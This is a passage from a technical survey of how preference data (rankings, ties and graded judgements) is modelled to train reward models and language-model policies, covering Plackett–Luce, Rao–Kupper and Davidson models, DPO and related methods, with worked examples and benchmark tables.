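The last rule resembles a shortcut that Tang and Feng report in many academic studies, which score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest and the lowest. If a noisy rater produced the order, keeping only those two would exaggerate the gaps between scores, because it selects responses that the noise happened to push far apart.

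### InstructGPT and Nectar

The best-known use of rank breaking is in OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how the developers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 36 pairs for a ranking of nine responses.

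The OpenAI team found that shuffling these pairs into one large dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the network trained on the same text eight times. The team instead kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, so that they contributed to a single update. This also saved computation, because the network had to score each response only once rather than once per pair. However, the loss function still treats the 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine as independent evidence, even though they are correlated.

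In 2023, researchers at Berkeley released Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt. They used it to train the reward model behind the chatbot Starling-7B. They fitted the Plackett–Luce likelihood to whole rankings instead of splitting each one into 21 pairs.

### How much a ranking is worth

The value of a ranking is easiest to calculate when the responses are equally good but each has its own score to estimate. With plenty of data, one choice of the best from $m$ responses then gives as much information about the scores as $2(1 - 1/m)$ separate comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. This number is one when $m = 2$ and stays below two however large $m$ is. A Plackett–Luce ranking is a series of such choices, so its value is the sum of theirs. The last three columns of the table give the equivalent number of separate comparisons.

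| Responses | Pairs in the ranking | Ranking, Plackett–Luce fit | Ranking, split into pairs | Best choice only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

A ranking of nine responses therefore gives about as much information as 12 separate comparisons, even though it contains 36 pairs. It still saves the rater work, because 12 comparisons would involve reading 24 responses instead of nine. Treating the 36 pairs as independent makes the error bars much too narrow.

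The small gap between the third and fourth columns illustrates a general result. Zhu and colleagues compare splitting rankings into pairs with fitting the full Plackett–Luce model, when rankings follow that model and the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the text. Both methods converge on the right weights, but the full fit has the smaller error in large samples. In simulations with three features, rankings of four or nine responses, and between 10 and 500 rankings, the full fit was more accurate as the sample grew, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine. Splitting allows the use of standard pairwise software, and in the equal-quality case above it would need only about 6% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine, to match the full fit.

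Lee and colleagues studied how the benefit grows with the length of the ranking. In their setting, an algorithm chooses which responses to show the rater and must eventually pick a good response to each prompt. Its error is the average amount by which its picks fall short of the best available response. After $T$ rankings of $K$ responses described by $d$ features, they prove that the error is at most of the order of

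$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that fades as $T$ grows. Earlier guarantees had stayed the same or become worse with longer rankings. One that Zhu and colleagues proved for the full fit grew with $K^2$, though they suspected that their analysis was loose. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can in general do better than the order of $d/(K\sqrt{T})$, which leaves a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ unexplained.

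The guarantee depends on $T$ and $K$ only through their product, which is the total number of responses shown. Rankings of eight reach the same bound as pairs in a quarter as many rounds, but each round has four times as many responses to read, so the total reading is the same. The actual saving from longer rankings may be larger than the bound implies.

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, rank breaking, which splits rankings into pairs, did better than the full Plackett–Luce loss, apparently the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues found. With sets of five responses, the error after 200 rounds was 0.02 with rank breaking and 0.04 with the full loss. But the algorithm also chose which responses to show. With the full loss, this choice required an average over possible rankings that Lee and colleagues had to approximate, while with pairs they could compute it exactly. They attribute the difference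 in error to this approximation. When they picked the sets at random, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.07 and 0.08. So the two results are compatible, since the full likelihood uses more of the information in a given set of rankings, while pairs are easier to compute with.

The same team ran tests with prompts from Nectar and from a search-engine dataset, and longer rankings again gave smaller errors. However, these rankings came from a reward model instead of GPT-4 or people, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. The tests therefore show that the algorithm works on realistic text, but they can't show whether real raters' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model.

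### When the rater names only the winner

The last column of the table is low because a best choice gives no information about the order of the losers. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, work out what this costs. They consider a fixed set of responses shown repeatedly, and ask how many judgements it takes to recover their order, allowing mistakes only between responses whose utilities differ by less than $\varepsilon$. Their results cover a broad family of noise distributions that includes the Gumbel and the normal. If $V$ is the largest variance the noise may have, the worst case needs a number of judgements of the order of

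$$\frac{V}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ for full rankings}, \qquad \frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ for best choices},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $P_{\min}$ is the winning probability of the response that wins least often. If that response wins 1% of the time, best choices need about 100 times as many judgements. Two poor responses reveal their order only through their rare wins.

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, reached a more optimistic conclusion for the Plackett–Luce model. Their method for ranking $n$ items from best choices needs on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, even when some items rarely win, and having the rater list their top $m$ choices in order reduces that by a factor of $m$. Alovisetti and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to how each paper defines a mistake. Saha and Gopalan measure gaps in worth, while Alovisetti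 and colleagues measure them in utility. Worths of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by only 0.009, so confusing the two items hardly counts as a mistake when measured in worth, but their utilities differ by 2.3. Measuring in worth is adequate for a developer who wants only the best response, but not for one who needs the scores to distinguish a bad response from a terrible one.

An earlier robotics experiment had a similar result. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) tested both best choices and rankings on simulated driving and lunar landing, with 25 questions in each run. Learning from rankings of three options worked as well as learning from the best choice among five.

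### A comparison on robot tasks

Rankings from an AI rater are a harder test than rankings from a formula. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. In each of 182 rounds, the rater, GPT-5.6 Luna, received four groups of images drawn at random from the robot's past attempts and judged how close each image was to the finished task.

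The researchers fitted rankings of three, four or five images with Plackett–Luce and, after splitting the rankings into pairs, with Bradley–Terry. They also ran two purely pairwise methods, one of which had the model describe the images before choosing. Each figure below is the average success rate over five training runs.

| Method | Drawer | Door | Button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plackett–Luce, 3 images | 74% | 40% | 22% |
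| Plackett–Luce, 4 images | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Plackett–Luce, 5 images | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Split pairs, 3 images | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Split pairs, 4 images | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Split pairs, 5 images | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Pairs only | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs only, with description | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Splitting the rankings gave the higher average in six of the nine matched comparisons. Only one difference, which favoured Plackett–Luce for the button with five images, was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.045), and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.405). The abstract emphasises that Plackett–Luce matched or beat the other methods for at least one group size in every task. That reading is generous because it relies on choosing the best of three group sizes after seeing the results, and even then the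 drawer figure of 86% is below those of both pairwise methods.

More surprisingly, rankings showed no clear advantage over pairs, although a ranking of five should be worth about five comparisons. Five runs are too few to rule out a benefit. Success rates for the same method on the same task often ranged from near zero to 100%, so even large differences could be due to chance. The lower ranks may also have been unreliable, because the instructions required a complete order even when the images were hard to tell apart.

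The choice of images may matter more than the choice of model. In a smaller test on the drawer task, with one ranking of three images per round, Plackett–Luce succeeded 27% of the time with random images and 93% with images chosen to show different stages of the task. That test had only three runs for each way of choosing images, but the result fits the simulations of Lee and colleagues, in which choosing the sets well cut the error by at least half.

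### The price of using the whole ranking

A pairwise model uses one set of scores to explain choices between two responses, while Plackett–Luce assumes that the same scores explain every pick in a ranking, whichever responses remain. In a ranking of seven, the scores that explain the choice of the best from all seven must also explain the choice between the last two.

But real raters may think hard about first place and hurry through the rest. Suppose a rater picks the best of A, B and C according to worths of 3, 2 and 1, then orders the other two by tossing a coin. Fitting Plackett–Luce to a large number of these rankings gives worths of about 1.8, 1.3 and 1, which greatly understates how much better A is. Fitting the multinomial logit to the first choices alone would recover 3, 2 and 1. Here, including the lower places makes the scores worse, and splitting the rankings into pairs doesn't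 help, because the pairs include the coin tosses too.

The probability of a ranking also depends on whether the rater starts with the best response or the worst. If a rater repeatedly removes the worst remaining response, with probability proportional to one over its worth, the probability for every pair is the same as before, but C comes last 54.5% of the time instead of 58.3%. Only the rater who repeatedly chooses the best remaining response follows Plackett–Luce, and pairwise data can't distinguish the two kinds of rater.

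Long lists make such problems more likely. Zhu and colleagues analyze only short rankings because people struggle to compare many items at once, and they cite advice to ask about no more than seven. InstructGPT's longest rankings included more than seven responses.

A developer who has full rankings can check the assumption by fitting one set of scores to the first choices and another to the later ones. If the two sets differ by more than sampling error, it is safer to use only the top of each ranking. The check won't detect every failure, because when Luce's axiom does not hold, even the first choices depend on which other responses are in the set. This often happens when two responses are near-duplicates.

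## Ties and the strength of a preference

In the Bradley–Terry model, every comparison has a winner. In the opening example, responses C and D both name Cyril Ramaphosa, and D only adds a few words. Raters forced to choose will pick more or less at random, so the votes will split about evenly. Two poems will get the same split if half the readers prefer each one. If raters could declare a tie, most would probably do so for C and D, but few would for the poems.

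Forced winners end up in training data. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, give an example from a popular dataset. Two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois contain nearly the same facts, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5, yet the dataset marks one as preferred. Some developers discard close pairs instead. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the Llama 3 team did this. Discarding close pairs avoids false winners but wastes paid judgements.

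Leaderboards usually count each tie as half a win for both sides. In the Elo version that *am-ELO* (2025) describes, a win is worth 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the same rule to Chatbot Arena's Bradley–Terry scores. The rule uses every vote, but it treats 100 ties the same as 50 wins for each side, so it can't separate C and D from the poems.

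The half-win rule also affects the size of the gaps. Suppose A beats B in 30 comparisons, loses 10 and ties 60. If ties count as half-wins, A has 60% of the points and leads by 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the ties are dropped, A has 75% of the wins and leads by 1.10. Choosing between these figures requires a model of why raters declare ties.

### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that raters can't perceive small differences. In their model, a rater forms noisy impressions of both responses and declares a tie if the impressions differ by less than a threshold $\eta$. Writing $\pi_i = e^{u_i}$ for the worth of response $i$, as before, and $\nu = e^{\eta}$, this gives

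$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \nu\pi_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\pi_i\pi_j}{(\pi_i+\nu\pi_j)(\nu\pi_i+\pi_j)}.$$

The first formula is Bradley–Terry with the score gap reduced by $\eta$. Setting $\nu = 1$ removes the threshold and the ties.

Davidson started from Luce's axiom in 1970. He wanted the odds of a win against a loss to equal the ratio of the worths, which they don't in Rao and Kupper's model. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two worths, $g = \sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$:

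$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu g}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu g}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu g}.$$

In the Davidson model, $\nu = 0$ gives Bradley–Terry. The tie parameter has different meanings in the two models, so a Rao–Kupper value of 1.5 produces as many ties between equals as a Davidson value of 0.5. With equal worths, the chance of a win is 1/(1 + 1.5) under Rao–Kupper and 1/(1 + 1 + 0.5) under Davidson, both 40%. With worths of 4 and 1, the stronger output's chance of a win is 4/(4 + 1.5), or 73%, under Rao–Kupper and 4/(4 + 1 + 0.5 × 2), or 67%, under Davidson.

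| Worths | Rao–Kupper (win / loss / tie) | Davidson (win / loss / tie) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 40% / 40% / 20% | 40% / 40% / 20% |
| 4 to 1 | 73% / 14% / 13% | 67% / 17% / 17% |
| 100 to 1 | 98.5% / 0.7% / 0.8% | 94.3% / 0.9% / 4.7% |

When one output is four times as strong as the other, the odds of a win against a loss are 4 to 1 under Davidson and about 5 to 1 under Rao–Kupper. The probability of a tie also falls more slowly under Davidson as the gap in strength grows. For the record of 30 wins, 60 ties and 10 losses, A's estimated lead in log-strength is 0.67 under Rao–Kupper and 1.10 under Davidson. Dropping the ties also gives 1.10.

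As in the half-win rule, each response's results enter the log-likelihood of Davidson's model only as its wins plus half its ties. The fitted scores therefore reproduce that total for every response, just as Bradley–Terry scores reproduce total wins. If raters compare every pair equally often, Davidson's model and the half-win rule rank the responses identically and differ only in the gaps between scores.

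### What ties mean in chatbot votes

Ameli and colleagues fitted both models to 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were ties. They also fitted extended versions in which each chatbot has its own tie parameters, so two pairs with the same score gap can tie at different rates. The table gives the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair, with more weight on pairs that have more votes. The fitted and held-out columns use different numbers of votes, so errors can be compared only within a column.

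| Tie parameters | Rao–Kupper, fitted votes | Rao–Kupper, held-out votes | Davidson, fitted votes | Davidson, held-out votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| 1 per chatbot | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| 10 per chatbot | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| 20 per chatbot | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

The paper's headline improvement is two orders of magnitude. For individual pairs, the error falls to about a sixth on the votes used for fitting, but only to about half on held-out votes. The largest versions overfit, unsurprisingly, since they have about 2,700 parameters for 3,455 pairs.

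The choice of tie model hardly affects the leaderboard. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 30 versions of the three models, including Bradley–Terry with and without half-wins. Any two rankings had at least 98% of chatbot pairs in the same order. Most of the differences were among the weaker chatbots.

One tie parameter for all pairs may fit badly because a tie often depends more on the prompt than on the chatbots. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this on three sets of Arena votes, in which 30–40% were ties. They used four rating systems that update after every vote to predict each next result, including ties. Skipping the updates for ties slightly improved the predictions, by a relative average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of Bradley–Terry and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen votes made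 no difference. TrueSkill, which gained least, already has a threshold for ties much like Rao and Kupper's.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the chatbots' ratings had almost no effect on ties, which were only 4–11% less likely even in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps. In the worked example, by contrast, ties under the Rao–Kupper model become a third less likely when the worths change from equal to 4 to 1.

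Treating a tie as evidence of equal quality is safer in a reward model, which scores responses, than in a leaderboard, which scores whole systems. If two chatbots of very different ability are both asked for the capital of France, both will probably get it right. A tie then correctly records that the two responses are equally good, but it is only weak evidence that the chatbots are equally good in general.

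### Training on ties

In 2024, Guo and colleagues introduced TODO, a method that adds Rao and Kupper's threshold to direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method for training a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When a pair has a winner, TODO widens the gap between the two responses until the winner is well past the threshold. When the pair is tied, TODO narrows the gap, whereas ordinary DPO would train the policy to favor whichever response the dataset happened to list as the winner.

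They trained Mistral-7B on comparisons from UltraFeedback, where they counted equal GPT-4 scores as ties, and on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows how often the trained models picked the preferred response in held-out pairs.

| Training data | DPO | TODO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
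| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Adding ties made DPO worse on both datasets. TODO improved on the Arena votes but lost a little accuracy on UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback test had 1,500 pairs, so differences of a point or so there could easily be due to chance.

Some of TODO's advantage over DPO does not depend on ties. When the training data contained no ties, Mistral-7B averaged 71.0% after TODO and 66.2% after DPO on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3 8B, which averaged 71.0% and 70.8%. Without ties in the data, the threshold only requires the winner to lead by a larger margin.

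Chen and colleagues built both tie models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. Adding near-equal pairs made the results of ordinary DPO worse, but not those of the tie-aware versions. The ties also kept the trained policy closer to the original model, which is useful when a developer worries about drift but is a smaller benefit than better output.

### From ties to graded answers

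A tie is the weakest possible preference. Response times and repeated questions can indicate how strong other preferences are, but the simplest method is to ask. Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, show that developers lose information about strength when they keep only the direction of a preference. If A, B and C are rated 0, 5 and 4, B's wins over A and C look the same, even though C is rated nearly as high as B.

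Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three ways in which developers have adapted the Bradley–Terry loss to use grades:

- Llama 2's developers experimented with a margin $m$, which changes the loss to $-\log\sigma(u_{\text{winner}} - u_{\text{loser}} - m)$. The margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".
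- The developers of the HelpSteer2 dataset multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, so that a strong preference counts as three weak ones.
- Other developers replaced each win with a probability, such as 95% for the strongest grade and 65% for the weakest. These two targets correspond to score gaps of 2.9 and 0.6.

All three require someone to choose the numbers, and none includes a model of how raters choose a grade. The margin comes close to such a model, since with $m = \eta$ its loss is the same as the Rao–Kupper loss for a win. But it leaves out ties, so its probabilities don't add up to 1.

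An *ordinal model* represents the strength of a preference by adding more thresholds to Rao–Kupper and learning their positions from the data. For worths of 4 and 1, the score gap is 1.39, and the earlier tie threshold was about 0.41. Suppose raters say "much better" when their impressions differ by more than 1.5. The 73% who prefer the first response then divide into 47% who call it much better and 26% who call it better. The 14% who prefer the other response divide into 5% who call it much better and 9% who call it better, and 13% still declare a tie.

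Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models this way on two datasets with seven grades, using three base models and two benchmarks. They report that their best version, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, generally outperformed the older methods. However, it had a higher average than all three in only seven of the twelve combinations. With Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench against 80.2% for the best alternative, but with Zephyr-7B it scored 76.8% against 80.7%.

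The reported errors were also less extreme. Compared with plain Bradley–Terry, the number of errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and the average score gap in those errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The drop in the score gap is harder to interpret because the two models may use different scales, and a model whose scores are closer together will have smaller gaps in its errors.

Predicting the grades themselves remains difficult. On 448 held-out comparisons, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Reward models trained with the older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 16% and 49% respectively.

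### A distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) grades the responses instead of the comparisons. Its ordinal probabilistic reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, taken from the language model's probabilities for those digits. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than one drawn for the second. For example, if A gets a 7 with probability 60% and a 5 otherwise, while B gets a 6 or a 4 with equal probability, A wins 60% + 40% × 50% = 80% of the time.

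Training needs only ordinary choices between pairs. The reward is the average rating, but the full distribution can distinguish a response that is certainly a 5 from one that may be a 1 or a 9. Developers can also label some responses good, normal or bad, which steers their ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively.

The version built on Qwen2.5-32B averaged 74.2% on four reward-model benchmarks, against 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best of the older models in the comparison. In a fairer test, which used the same base model and changed only the loss, the advantage over Bradley–Terry was 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. With the quality labels, the 32B model's average fell slightly to 73.9%, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy halved, from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

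On a separate role-playing test, Bradley–Terry scored 66.3%, Bradley–Terry with a margin 67.9%, the new model 68.1%, and the new model with quality labels 70.2%. Adding a simple margin to Bradley–Terry therefore raised the score nearly as much as using the new loss alone, and the largest gain came from additional human labels.

### When grades only add noise

Discarding the grades can sometimes give a better ranking. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves this for a model without ties in which the utility gap affects which response a rater prefers but not how strongly the rater says so. A rater who prefers A is then as likely to say "much better" when A is barely ahead as when A is far ahead. This could happen if some raters use strong words out of habit.

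They rank responses by adding up points. With binary answers, a response gains one point for a win and loses one for a defeat. With graded answers, it gains or loses points equal to the grade. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, and each grade is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. A then averages 0.2 points per comparison with binary answers and 0.4 with graded ones. The average doubles, but the standard deviation more than doubles, from 0.98 to 2.12, so the graded total needs about 17% more comparisons to be equally reliable.

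Xu and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, binary answers always outperform graded ones once there are enough comparisons, and that the benefit is larger when the grades vary more relative to their average. In their simulations with two items, graded answers did better when there were few comparisons, probably because binary votes often split evenly. With 40 items, binary answers did better at every sample size tested.

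The result depends on treating grades as points. Under the same assumptions, including the grades would not change the utilities estimated by maximum likelihood, because the probability of an answer is a factor for its direction times a factor for its strength, and only the direction factor contains the utilities. By contrast, the strengths do affect a fit with HelpSteer2's scaled loss, which counts a "much better" as three comparisons whether or not it is better evidence than a "slightly better".

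Grades help if raters use stronger words for larger differences between responses, as the ordinal model assumes. In the example with 47% "much better" and 5% "much worse", the odds in favour of the first response are about 9 to 1 among strong answers, but less than 3 to 1 among mild ones. Under Xu and colleagues' assumptions, the two odds would be equal. A developer can test whether the grades are informative by showing the same pairs to a second group of raters. If the second group agrees with the first group's choice no more often on pairs graded "much better" than on pairs graded "slightly better", the developer should keep only the direction of each preference.

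## From fitted scores to a reward model and a trained policy

Developers usually fit a reward model and then train the policy against it, while direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the two steps. Both approaches depend on a choice model, and errors in the fitted scores can become much larger errors in the policy.

### Fitting the reward model

A language model turns any text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, from which its last layer predicts the next word or word fragment. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and adding a linear layer that reduces the embedding to a single number. This number is the reward $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. For a comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the training loss is the usual Bradley–Terry one,

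$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the network gives response B a reward of 1.2 and response C a reward of 0.4, it predicts that a rater will prefer B 69% of the time. The loss is 0.37 if the rater prefers B and 1.17 if the rater prefers C. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the dataset. This includes the weights that compute the embedding, unless the developer freezes them.

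Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't determine the overall level of that prompt's rewards, and developers often shift the rewards to average zero. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this level doesn't affect the best policy, so rewards don't need to be comparable across prompts for policy training.

### How the penalty turns scores into probabilities

From here on, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model from which training starts. The usual objective for each prompt is

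$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the base model. Penalizing it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. A larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty.

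The best policy has a simple formula. Let

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

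Calculating $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response, so developers approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Under the formula, a reward gap of $g$ multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{g/\beta}$. For two responses that the base model gives the same probability, the table shows the favoured response's share of their combined probability after training.

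| Penalty $\beta$ | Raters split 50–50, one reward 0.1 too high | Raters split 51–49, rewards correct | Raters split 70–30, rewards correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52.5% | 51.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 59.9% | 99.98% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 69.0% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 98.2% | over 99.99% |

An error of 0.1 would be hard to notice in the reward model, since it changes a predicted preference by only 2.5 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.05, the same error makes one of two equally good responses more than seven times as likely as the other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn of this magnification in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

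The right-hand columns show that accurate rewards don't prevent it. With no penalty, the optimal policy always gives the response that 51% of raters prefer, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences *preference collapse*.

A penalty of $\beta = 1$ reproduces the raters' split in the table, but only because the base model gave the responses equal probability. Suppose it instead gives C nine times the probability of B, while 70% of raters prefer B. The trained policy then gives B only 21% of their combined probability when $\beta = 1$, and 99.8% when $\beta = 0.1$. Setting $\beta$ to about 0.28 would match the raters' 70%, but that value would be wrong for another prompt where the base model's relative probabilities are different.

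Xiao and colleagues remove the base model's influence by replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output. The optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, as in the multinomial logit. In practice they apply this only to responses that resemble natural language. In their experiments, the divergence between the policy and the distribution implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This divergence measures agreement with the reward model, not whether the rewards are correct. Matching the raters also isn't always desirable. If 30% of raters wrongly believe that Jacob Zuma is president, the policy shouldn't name him 30% of the time.

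### Putting the policy in place of the reward

DPO uses the formula for the optimal policy in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Write $\hat r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the reward that a policy implies. Putting $\hat r$ into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss,

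$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big).$$

Minimising it requires only the recorded comparisons, with no new responses from the policy.

Suppose the policy has doubled the probability of B and halved that of C, relative to the base model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied gap is $0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14$, so the predicted preference for B is only 53.5%. To represent a 70% preference, the policy must raise the odds of B against C by a factor of $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. This matches the 99.98% in the table above, since DPO has the same optimum.

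Each training step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, with a weight of $\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)$. The weight is close to 1 when the policy scores the loser far above the winner, and close to 0 when it scores the winner far above the loser. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues, leaving out the weight could make the model's output degenerate.

The paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) proves that, under mild assumptions, writing the reward in terms of the policy loses no generality, because every reward function can be represented by some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. But if the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, DPO trains the policy directly towards the wrong probabilities.

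Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and single-turn dialogue, in tests with language models of up to 6 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues cite later studies that favour a separate reward model. This may be because DPO learns only from recorded responses, whereas a reward model can also score new responses that the policy generates during training.

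The substitution works for rankings too. If a rater ranks $K$ responses in the order $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K$, the Plackett–Luce version of the loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\hat r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r(y_j)}}.$$

The unknown term again cancels because it multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by $Z(x)^\beta$. With two responses, this is ordinary DPO. If the rater names only the best response, only the first term of the sum remains, which gives the multinomial logit.

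### Swapping in other choice models

Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), which Tang and Feng presented at ICLR 2026, generalises this step. A developer picks a choice model whose probabilities depend on the responses only through their rewards, replaces the rewards with $\hat r$, and trains the policy to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Tang and Feng tried a version of the Mallows model and the multinomial logit, whose loss other researchers had already used without the choice-model interpretation.

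Their Mallows model measures the distance between rankings with the reverse major index instead of Kendall's distance, because this gives a simple formula for choices. If $d_i$ responses in the set $S$ stand above response $i$ in the central ranking, raters pick $i$ with probability

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\phi^{d_i}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{|S|-1}}.$$

With three responses and $\phi = 1/2$, the probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%. For any pair, raters pick the higher-ranked response two thirds of the time, however far apart the two are.

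The corresponding loss counts how many responses the policy scores above the rater's choice. A count moves in jumps, which gradient-based training can't follow, so Tang and Feng replace each jump with a smooth logistic curve. For a pair, the loss becomes

$$-\log\phi(x)\; \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big),$$

where an entropy-based estimate of $\phi(x)$ gives more weight to prompts with less variable preferences.

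The Mallows loss has an upper limit, while DPO's does not. If the policy puts the rejected response ahead by 5 units of implied reward, DPO weights that pair's gradient by 0.99, but the Mallows loss weights it by only 0.007 before the prompt weight. Training with the Mallows loss therefore concentrates on close pairs and has little effect on pairs where the policy's ranking strongly contradicts the rater's. This is useful when the rater made a mistake, but it also leaves the policy's own large mistakes mostly uncorrected.

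Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses to UltraFeedback prompts, which a reward model from the Skywork series had rated. They compared the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged how often each trained model beat reference answers from older versions of GPT-4. AlpacaEval also reports a win rate adjusted for length, because judges tend to favour longer answers. The last column of the table shows the win rate against the preferred responses in UltraFeedback's test set.

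| Method and form of data | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 24.8% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 42.5% |
| IPO, pairs | 38.0% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 58.4% |
| SimPO, pairs | 44.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
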